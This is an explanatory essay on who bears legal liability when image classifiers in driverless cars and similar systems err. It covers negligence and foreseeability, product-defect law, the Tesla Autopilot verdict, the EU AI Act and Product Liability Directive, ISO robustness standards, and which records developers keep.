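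When a classifier refuses to classify something, the system also needs a safe action to take. The shoe classifier can send a doubtful shoe round the conveyor belt again, where it will probably land at a different angle. The sign reader can show no speed limit and leave the decision to the driver. Ignoring an unidentified object in the road is dangerous, so the car should slow down for anything solid that may cross its path before working out what it is. Stopping can also be dangerous, for instance in the fast lane of a motorway. If a fallback is unpleasant or disruptive, false alarms will create pressure to weaken it, as happened with Uber's one-second delay.

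Human reviewers need time to decide. The operator in Tempe would have had almost none if she had waited for the alarm, which sounded 0.2 seconds before impact. Reviewers also need to see the original image and its context as well as a label and a score. They need few enough cases to stay attentive, and a developer can measure their attention by slipping in cases with known answers. Finally, their decision has to control what happens next. *Omnilert*, a page by the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, which represents the students, recommends that cancellations go automatically into the police dispatch system, that dispatchers check an alert's status before sending anyone, and that officers know when a call began with an AI alert. The inspector general recommended reviewing how many people receive alerts and having everyone view them in the company's app instead of in text messages.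 With a check at dispatch, the principal's mistake would probably have gone no further than a phone call, because the reviewers had cancelled the alert 11 minutes before she reported it.

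## Judging what a developer could have foreseen and controlled

When a misclassification injures someone despite such safeguards, a court may have to decide whether the developer should have prevented it. Suppose the classifier in a driverless car labels an overturned bus as a road sign, and the car hits the bus. The developer had never tested the classifier on overturned buses. In the United States, an injured passenger can claim that the developer was negligent, meaning it failed to take reasonable care, or that the car was a defective product. The details vary by state, and the European Union has its own rules.

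### Foreseeability in negligence

US courts may consider foreseeability at three stages, as Abungu (2026) explains in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*. A judge first decides whether the developer owed the passenger a duty of care. A jury then usually decides whether the developer breached that duty, and whether the breach was closely enough connected to the injury to count as its proximate cause.

At the breach stage, most courts don't require the exact injury to have been foreseeable. Abungu repeats an example from the legal scholar Jonathan Cardi, in which two friends get equally drunk and drive home. One hits a mailbox and the other kills two teenagers, but they were equally negligent because they created the same risks. By the same reasoning, two developers who release the same poorly tested classifier are equally careless, even if only one of their cars encounters an overturned bus.

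It is therefore usually enough that the error was foreseeable in kind. That is easy to show for the bus, because researchers have published failures on vehicles in unusual poses since 2018. How often the error occurs matters for the next question, which is how much care was reasonable. Jurors weigh the likelihood and severity of the harm against the precautions available. In 1947 Judge Learned Hand expressed this as a formula, under which leaving out a precaution is negligent if

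B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of harm without it and L the size of the loss. For example, suppose a fleet meets 500 overturned vehicles a year and hits 2% of them, at an average cost of $500,000 per crash. If a radar check would prevent eight of the ten crashes, it would save $4 million a year. A developer that left it out to save $1 million a year would look careless. If the crashes were 20 times rarer, the check would save only $200,000, and leaving it out might be reasonable.

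A developer that has never measured the rate can't make this comparison, but ignorance is a weak defence because courts also consider what the developer should have known. Courts are supposed to avoid hindsight, so a study published after the car went on sale can't show that selling it was careless, although it may show that the developer should have updated the software.

Nobody could have predicted which bus the classifier would get wrong, and the breach question doesn't depend on whether anyone could. But lawyers can make that an issue again by choosing between accurate descriptions of the accident. The passenger's lawyer will say that classifiers fail on vehicles in unusual poses, while the developer's lawyer will say that nobody could have expected a white bus on its right side in low sun to look like a sign.

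The choice between them matters most at the duty stage. Courts in Arizona and Wisconsin no longer consider foreseeability when deciding duty, but most states do, and many look closely at the particular injury or risk. Abungu, who writes about highly autonomous AI agents, proposes that judges decide duty by broad category and leave the details to the jury. Judges would accept, for example, that such agents can foreseeably injure people by malfunctioning. This approach suits classifiers too, because a court that required a developer to have foreseen the particular image would excuse nearly every developer, including those that did no testing.

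Proximate cause requires the injury to be of the same general nature as the foreseeable risk. A collision with the bus clearly meets that test. An unexpected chain of events can defeat a claim even when some harm was foreseeable. For example, a claim might fail if the car misread a sign and stopped safely, but another driver swerved around it and brought down a power line, cutting power to a hospital.

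### Errors that users cannot recognise

*Negligence and AI's Human Users* (Selbst, 2020) makes the most careful argument that AI strains these rules, though it concerns people who rely on AI tools, such as doctors, rather than developers. Selbst accepts that the usual tests of foreseeability cause little trouble. If a diagnostic tool fails, both the type of harm, a misdiagnosis, and the victim, a patient, are expected. The exact manner of harm need not be foreseeable, so knowing that the tool sometimes errs may be enough to make its errors "generally foreseeable".

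A doctor who uses an AI tool may have no way to distinguish a good recommendation from a bad one, because many of these tools are designed to find patterns that people can't see. If using the tool was reasonable in the first place, a court must then hold the doctor liable for all of its errors or for none. Selbst expects courts to choose none, which would leave injured patients without compensation.

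Selbst treats machine vision as an exception because anyone can see whether a picture shows a bus, but that helps only if the person is looking and has time to act. The operator in Tempe could have recognised a pedestrian, but she was looking down. Selbst also points out that people are bad at watching a machine for hours and then suddenly taking over. Because negligence law still punishes momentary lapses of attention, an operator may be blamed for a danger that the average person could not have averted.

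The all-or-nothing choice is less of a problem when the developer is the defendant. A doctor sees one recommendation at a time, but a developer can test the system on thousands of images, add sensors and restrict where it runs. These steps lower the error rate even if nobody knows which images will cause the remaining errors. A jury can ask whether the developer did enough, as long as it accepts that some errors will remain after reasonable care.

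Selbst suggests in a footnote that dealing with adversarial examples may become a reasonable expectation, more likely under product liability than as a duty of the user. Even the best defences still fail often, so dealing with them can only mean making the resulting errors rarer or less harmful.

Abungu argues instead that developers choose unpredictability. They could build decision trees or shallow networks, which are easier to understand, but prefer complex networks because these are more accurate. It would then be unfair to let them use that unpredictability to escape liability.

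This argument is only partly convincing for image classifiers. Simple classifiers are easier to inspect but can be just as brittle, as Goodfellow and colleagues found with a linear one. A less accurate network would also make more everyday errors, so choosing the more accurate one may be the careful decision. The argument is stronger for what happens after classification. A developer decides whether the car may ignore a solid object because of its label, and can change that rule without making the classifier less accurate.

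### Proving that the developer was careless

In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan argues that courts can judge narrow systems such as self-driving cars by examining the company's policies, its decision to release the product and the overall accident rate. They don't need to explain a network's output any more than they need to explain what happened in a careless driver's brain. Ramakrishnan therefore thinks some scholars exaggerate the risk that courts will get lost in the inner workings of neural networks in such cases. The evidence on classifiers supports this view, since a developer can measure how often a classifier fails on overturned vehicles without explaining any of the failures.

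Causation is harder to prove. The passenger has to show that the missing precaution would have prevented this crash, and better testing might not have led to a better classifier. But if the car saved the image of the bus, an expert can run an experiment that is impossible with a human driver. The expert trains new versions of the classifier with overturned vehicles in the data and tests each one on the saved image. Several versions are needed because networks that differ only in their random seed often disagree about unusual pictures. If 45 of 50 versions recognise the bus, the missing training data probably made the difference. Ramakrishnan adds that courts have often relaxed the proof of causation where the ordinary rule would shut out a category of deserving plaintiffs.

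Ramakrishnan also proposes an easier way to prove breach. If an AI model "clearly contravenes legitimate expectations of safe performance", the plaintiff could take the case to a jury without further evidence of carelessness, though the jury could still find for the developer. The proposal is aimed at foundation models, the large general-purpose models that include today's vision-language models. It resembles res ipsa loquitur ("the thing speaks for itself"), an old rule that lets a jury infer negligence from the kind of accident that negligence usually causes.

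The strength of this inference depends on how much care reduces errors. Suppose half of all cars come from careful developers and miss one obstacle in 10,000, while the other half come from careless developers and miss one in 1,000. Then ten out of every eleven misses involve a careless developer. But if the careless developers' cars miss only 1.2 in 10,000, that share falls to about 55%, and a miss is hardly evidence of carelessness. The inference therefore works well for a car that drives into a bus in daylight, if ordinary precautions would nearly always have prevented the crash. It works less well for an attack with an invisible pattern, because careful developers' classifiers also fail under such attacks.

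### The incentive not to look

In *The Foreseeability Paradox*, Rane argues that people can't predict harmful AI behaviour by instinct, and that the developers who could discover it through testing have the least incentive to do so. The evidence on images supports the claim about instinct, since the changes to an image that look worst to people often aren't the ones that cause the most errors.

Ramakrishnan explains how liability can discourage testing. A company that investigates a risk can cite the investigation as evidence of reasonable care. But the investigation also creates evidence that the product causes harm and that the company knew it. That evidence may expose the company to punitive damages, which are meant to punish the defendant rather than compensate the victim.

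For classifiers, the paradox applies more to error rates than to kinds of error. Researchers have already published descriptions of the main kinds, so a developer gains little by not investigating them. But usually only the developer can measure how often its classifier fails on its customers' roads, and it might prefer to have no record of that rate.

Rane proposes a set of presumptions about AI that developers could rebut by publishing analyses of how the system behaves, having independent parties test it on a representative sample of actual uses, and making the data and code available for checking. This would reward developers for testing that liability may otherwise discourage.

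Some details of Rane's proposal are questionable. It includes a presumption against using AI where its decisions have a significant chance of harming people. Driverless cars would have to overcome that presumption, even though Waymo's have had far fewer serious crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance. Rane also wants the independent tests to represent the full range of actual uses, but nobody can list everything that a camera will see. Courts should give credit for a well-documented search for failures even if it is incomplete.

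Ramakrishnan doubts that any liability rule can solve the problem. Legislatures could impose extra damages on developers who fail to look for harms or to employ independent evaluators, but Ramakrishnan concludes that frontier AI also needs regulation that applies before harm occurs and gives outsiders the power to check developers' work.

### Strict liability and compensation funds

Under strict liability, a developer pays for the harm its system causes, however careful it was. Ramakrishnan discusses the legal scholar Gabriel Weil's argument for strict liability, which is that negligence law can't deal with failures that no known precaution would have prevented. Ramakrishnan replies that releasing a system despite a large remaining risk can itself be negligent. On either view, the maker of a car that often hits overturned vehicles would have to pay. If a careful maker's cars very rarely did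 so, the maker would have to pay an injured passenger only under strict liability.

Under strict liability, companies would still have an incentive to avoid testing. Evidence of fault could lead to punitive damages, and evidence that the product causes harm would cost the company more because it couldn't defend itself by showing that it took care.

Kenneth Abraham and Robert Rabin proposed in 2019 that manufacturers of highly automated vehicles pay into a fund for people injured in crashes. Victims would not have to prove fault or a defect, so nobody would need to argue about what was foreseeable. This helps when expert evidence about a neural network could cost more than the compensation for a minor injury. But if every manufacturer paid the same amount per car, none could lower its payments by making its cars safer, so contributions would have to reflect each manufacturer's crash record.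 A fund would also reduce the number of lawsuits that reveal companies' internal decisions, and Ramakrishnan counts such disclosure among the benefits of negligence law.

### Product liability

Selbst sets out the three kinds of product defect that US law recognises. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the blueprint, such as a badly mounted camera. If every car of the same model would mislabel the bus, the passenger has to show a design defect or a failure to warn.

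Under one common test, a product's design is defective if a reasonable alternative design existed and leaving it out made the product not reasonably safe. The other common test depends on what consumers would expect. A published defence can serve as evidence of an alternative, but the passenger must also show that the alternative was reasonable. For example, worst-of-10 training greatly reduced errors on rotated and shifted ImageNet images without lowering accuracy on unaltered ones, though training took about six times as long. A developer whose product had to handle tilted images would find it hard to justify leaving this out. Leaving out adversarial training is easier to justify, because it usually increases errors on unaltered images, and the developer could argue that it would have injured more people.

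The alternative must also be one that would have prevented the accident in question. Later attacks have broken many published defences. Retraining a classifier on poses it had misclassified did little to help it recognise new objects of the same kind, so a passenger could not assume that training on photographs of other overturned buses would have fixed the problem.

A published test is more directly relevant to failure to warn, because it helps to show what the manufacturer should have known. A useful warning has to tell people what to do. "Take over if you see a vehicle lying on its side" might prevent a crash, but "the system may not recognise all objects" is of little help. Even a specific warning can't help a passenger in a car without a steering wheel, and it doesn't reach the people inside the bus, so the manufacturer may still need a safer design.

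These rules apply more easily to a car than to a classifier sold as an online service. Selbst notes that courts have been more willing to impose liability when software inside a larger product fails and injures someone than when software merely crashes.

### The Autopilot verdict in Florida

In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a Florida jury considered an April 2019 crash in Key Largo involving Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. A Tesla with Autopilot on drove through a T-junction and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside it. The driver had dropped his phone and was reaching for it with his foot on the accelerator. The plaintiffs argued that Autopilot neither braked nor warned him in time, and that Tesla should not have let it run on roads it was not designed for. Tesla argued that the driver was responsible.

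In August 2025 the jury assigned a third of the responsibility to Tesla and ordered it to pay about $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla said it would appeal, and in February 2026 the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict. The jurors assigned the other two thirds of the responsibility to the driver, so Rane goes too far in writing that they found Tesla's attempt to shift the blame unconvincing.

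The jury also heard about which roads Autopilot could run on and how Tesla had described it, so the verdict doesn't establish that poor machine vision alone makes a car defective. The argument about roads is the most relevant to developers of classifiers, because a company that states the conditions its system is meant for but lets it run elsewhere has identified a way to control errors and hasn't used it.

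### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, reserves its most detailed safety requirements for "high-risk" systems. These include classifiers that serve as safety components in managing road traffic, perhaps by detecting stopped cars in a tunnel, and can include AI safety components in certain regulated products, such as lifts. The shoe classifier on its conveyor belt would not count as high-risk. Cars have their own approval rules, so most of the requirements below don't apply directly to the driverless car or the sign reader.

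Article 9 requires providers to manage risks throughout a system's life. They must identify and reduce "known and reasonably foreseeable" risks, including those from foreseeable misuse, and test the system against measures and thresholds set in advance. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Providers must state the accuracy in the instructions and make the system as resilient as possible to errors and inconsistencies. Where appropriate, they must also take measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks, explicitly including adversarial examples. These duties require providers to know the kinds of error and measure their rates, but not to predict which image will fail.

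The EU has postponed these duties, most of which would have started in August 2026. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act, such as road traffic management, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products. One reason for the delay was a lack of official technical standards. Systems that follow them will count as complying with the matching requirements. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, in October 2026 and are still developing the rest.

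Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, complains of "excessive demand on high-risk AI systems" and calls the 2026 changes "more cosmetic than real". The resilience requirement is clearly open to such criticism. If it meant that no adversarial example may succeed, no ordinary image classifier could comply, since even the most robust network on CIFAR-10 fails on about a quarter of attacked images.

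But the Act uses phrases such as "appropriate" and "as resilient as possible", which allow for a system that makes some errors and contains them. The more serious problem is that nobody yet knows what level of robustness is appropriate. The maker of the tunnel classifier can't tell whether 60% robust accuracy would pass, or whether the money would be better spent on a second sensor. Postponement gives the standards bodies time to set the level, but doesn't make it easier to set.

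### The new Product Liability Directive

The EU updated its 1985 product liability rules in 2024, according to the European Commission's *Liability for defective products*. The new directive treats software as a product. It covers products that go on sale or into use after 9 December 2026, and older ones stay under the previous rules. Injured people must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between the two, but they don't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless.

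Courts will presume a defect, unless the manufacturer proves otherwise, in circumstances that include the manufacturer's failure to disclose relevant evidence, a breach of mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the damage, and an obvious malfunction during foreseeable use. The presumption for obvious malfunctions resembles Ramakrishnan's proposal. The delay to the AI Act affects the presumption for breaches of safety rules, because a provider can't breach requirements that don't yet apply.

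A manufacturer can escape liability by proving that the defect could not have been discovered given the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge when the product went on sale or into use, or while it remained under the manufacturer's control. The manufacturer's own ignorance is irrelevant. In a 1997 case about the old directive, the European Court of Justice held that the standard is the most advanced knowledge available, provided it was accessible. Member states may exclude this defence.

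This makes it hard to use the defence for well-known kinds of error. Published papers have described adversarial examples since 2013 and pose failures since 2018. If the defect is a tendency to miss vehicles lying on their sides, a test with 3D models would have revealed it, even though the manufacturer might argue that nobody could have known about this particular picture of a bus. The defence is more likely to succeed for an entirely new kind of failure, but a manufacturer that can still update the software may lose the defence once someone publishes that failure.

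A discoverable error is also not necessarily a defect. Under the directive, a product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires, and nobody is entitled to expect a classifier that never makes mistakes.

### Technical standards

Neither EU law specifies how to measure robustness, but ISO/IEC 24029, an international standard on the robustness of neural networks, describes some methods. Its first part, from 2021, surveys statistical, formal and empirical methods, which roughly means measuring performance on samples, proving properties mathematically, and trying the system out in practice. The second part, from 2023, covers formal methods, in which developers state a property, such as "the label stays the same", and the range of inputs over which it should hold, then try to prove it. The standard doesn't set a passing score or specify which range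 matters for a given product, so a company could follow it correctly and still prove something irrelevant to overturned buses.

ISO 21448, published in 2022 for road vehicles, concerns dangers that arise even though nothing has broken. The camera and software work as designed, but the design can't cope with the situation, or people misuse it in a foreseeable way. The standard divides driving scenarios into four groups:

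| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | A clean sign in daylight | An overturned bus that the classifier often misses |
| Unknown | A new sign design that it happens to read correctly | A reflection that nobody has thought to test |

Developers first address known hazards by improving the system or restricting its use. They then look for unknown ones, for example through long test drives and random simulated scenes, until they can argue that the remaining risk is acceptably small. They keep monitoring after release because some hazards will only appear on the road. This is a realistic way to handle an incomplete list of test conditions, but the estimate of the remaining risk has all the limits of testing for rare errors.

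In US negligence law, following industry practice is evidence of care but not proof of it. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held tugboat owners liable because their tugs lacked working radios that would have warned them of a storm, even though most other owners didn't provide them. A developer that meets an ISO standard may likewise have to explain why it ignored a cheap precaution that the standard doesn't mention.

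### Predictability and control in the law of weapons

The law of war also requires some foresight. Article 36 of the 1977 First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires states to determine whether a new weapon would be unlawful "in some or all circumstances". Article 51 prohibits attacks with weapons that can't be directed at a specific military target, and Article 57 requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify their targets. None of these articles mentions classifiers or sets a maximum error rate.

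Reviewers of a weapon that relies on a classifier would need to know the classifier's accuracy under each set of conditions. A review of the Air Force's experimental program based on the first sensor could not have justified using the program with the second. A commander would also need some way to tell when conditions had moved outside those tested, since the program's confidence stayed high.

### Records that let others judge

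A court or auditor can assess a developer's decisions only if somebody recorded them at the time. For the driverless car and the bus, the most useful records would be:

1. **Operating conditions.** The file should state the roads, speeds, light and weather for which the developer designed the car, how the car detects that it has left them, and what it does then.

2. **Tests run.** Each result should identify the exact version of the classifier, because retraining can change its weaknesses. The file also needs the test images, the details of every change and attack that the testers tried, and a list of the conditions that nobody tested.

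3. **Failures found.** A single accuracy figure would hide the bus. The developer should keep the failing images themselves and report error rates separately for each condition, with their margins of error.

4. **Measures considered.** This part should include the precautions that the developer rejected, with their cost, their expected benefit and their effect on ordinary accuracy. Jurors need these figures to compare B with P × L, or to decide whether an alternative design was reasonable.

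5. **Monitoring after release.** The car should save images, labels, confidences and its own actions around every crash and near miss. The developer should also record complaints, newly published failures, and when it responded to them.

Every entry needs a date, because the court has to judge what the developer could have known at the time. Under the AI Act, providers of high-risk systems will have to keep technical documentation for ten years and automatic logs for at least six months. Without such logs, investigators in Tempe could not have traced the changing labels.

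These records can also hurt the developer. If they show that its engineers knew the classifier missed most overturned vehicles, and that managers rejected an effective radar check to save $1 million a year, the passenger will probably win. The developer has a strong defence against negligence, even though the car hit the bus, if the records show that it installed the check, tested it with vehicles on their sides, and had good reason to expect it to work.
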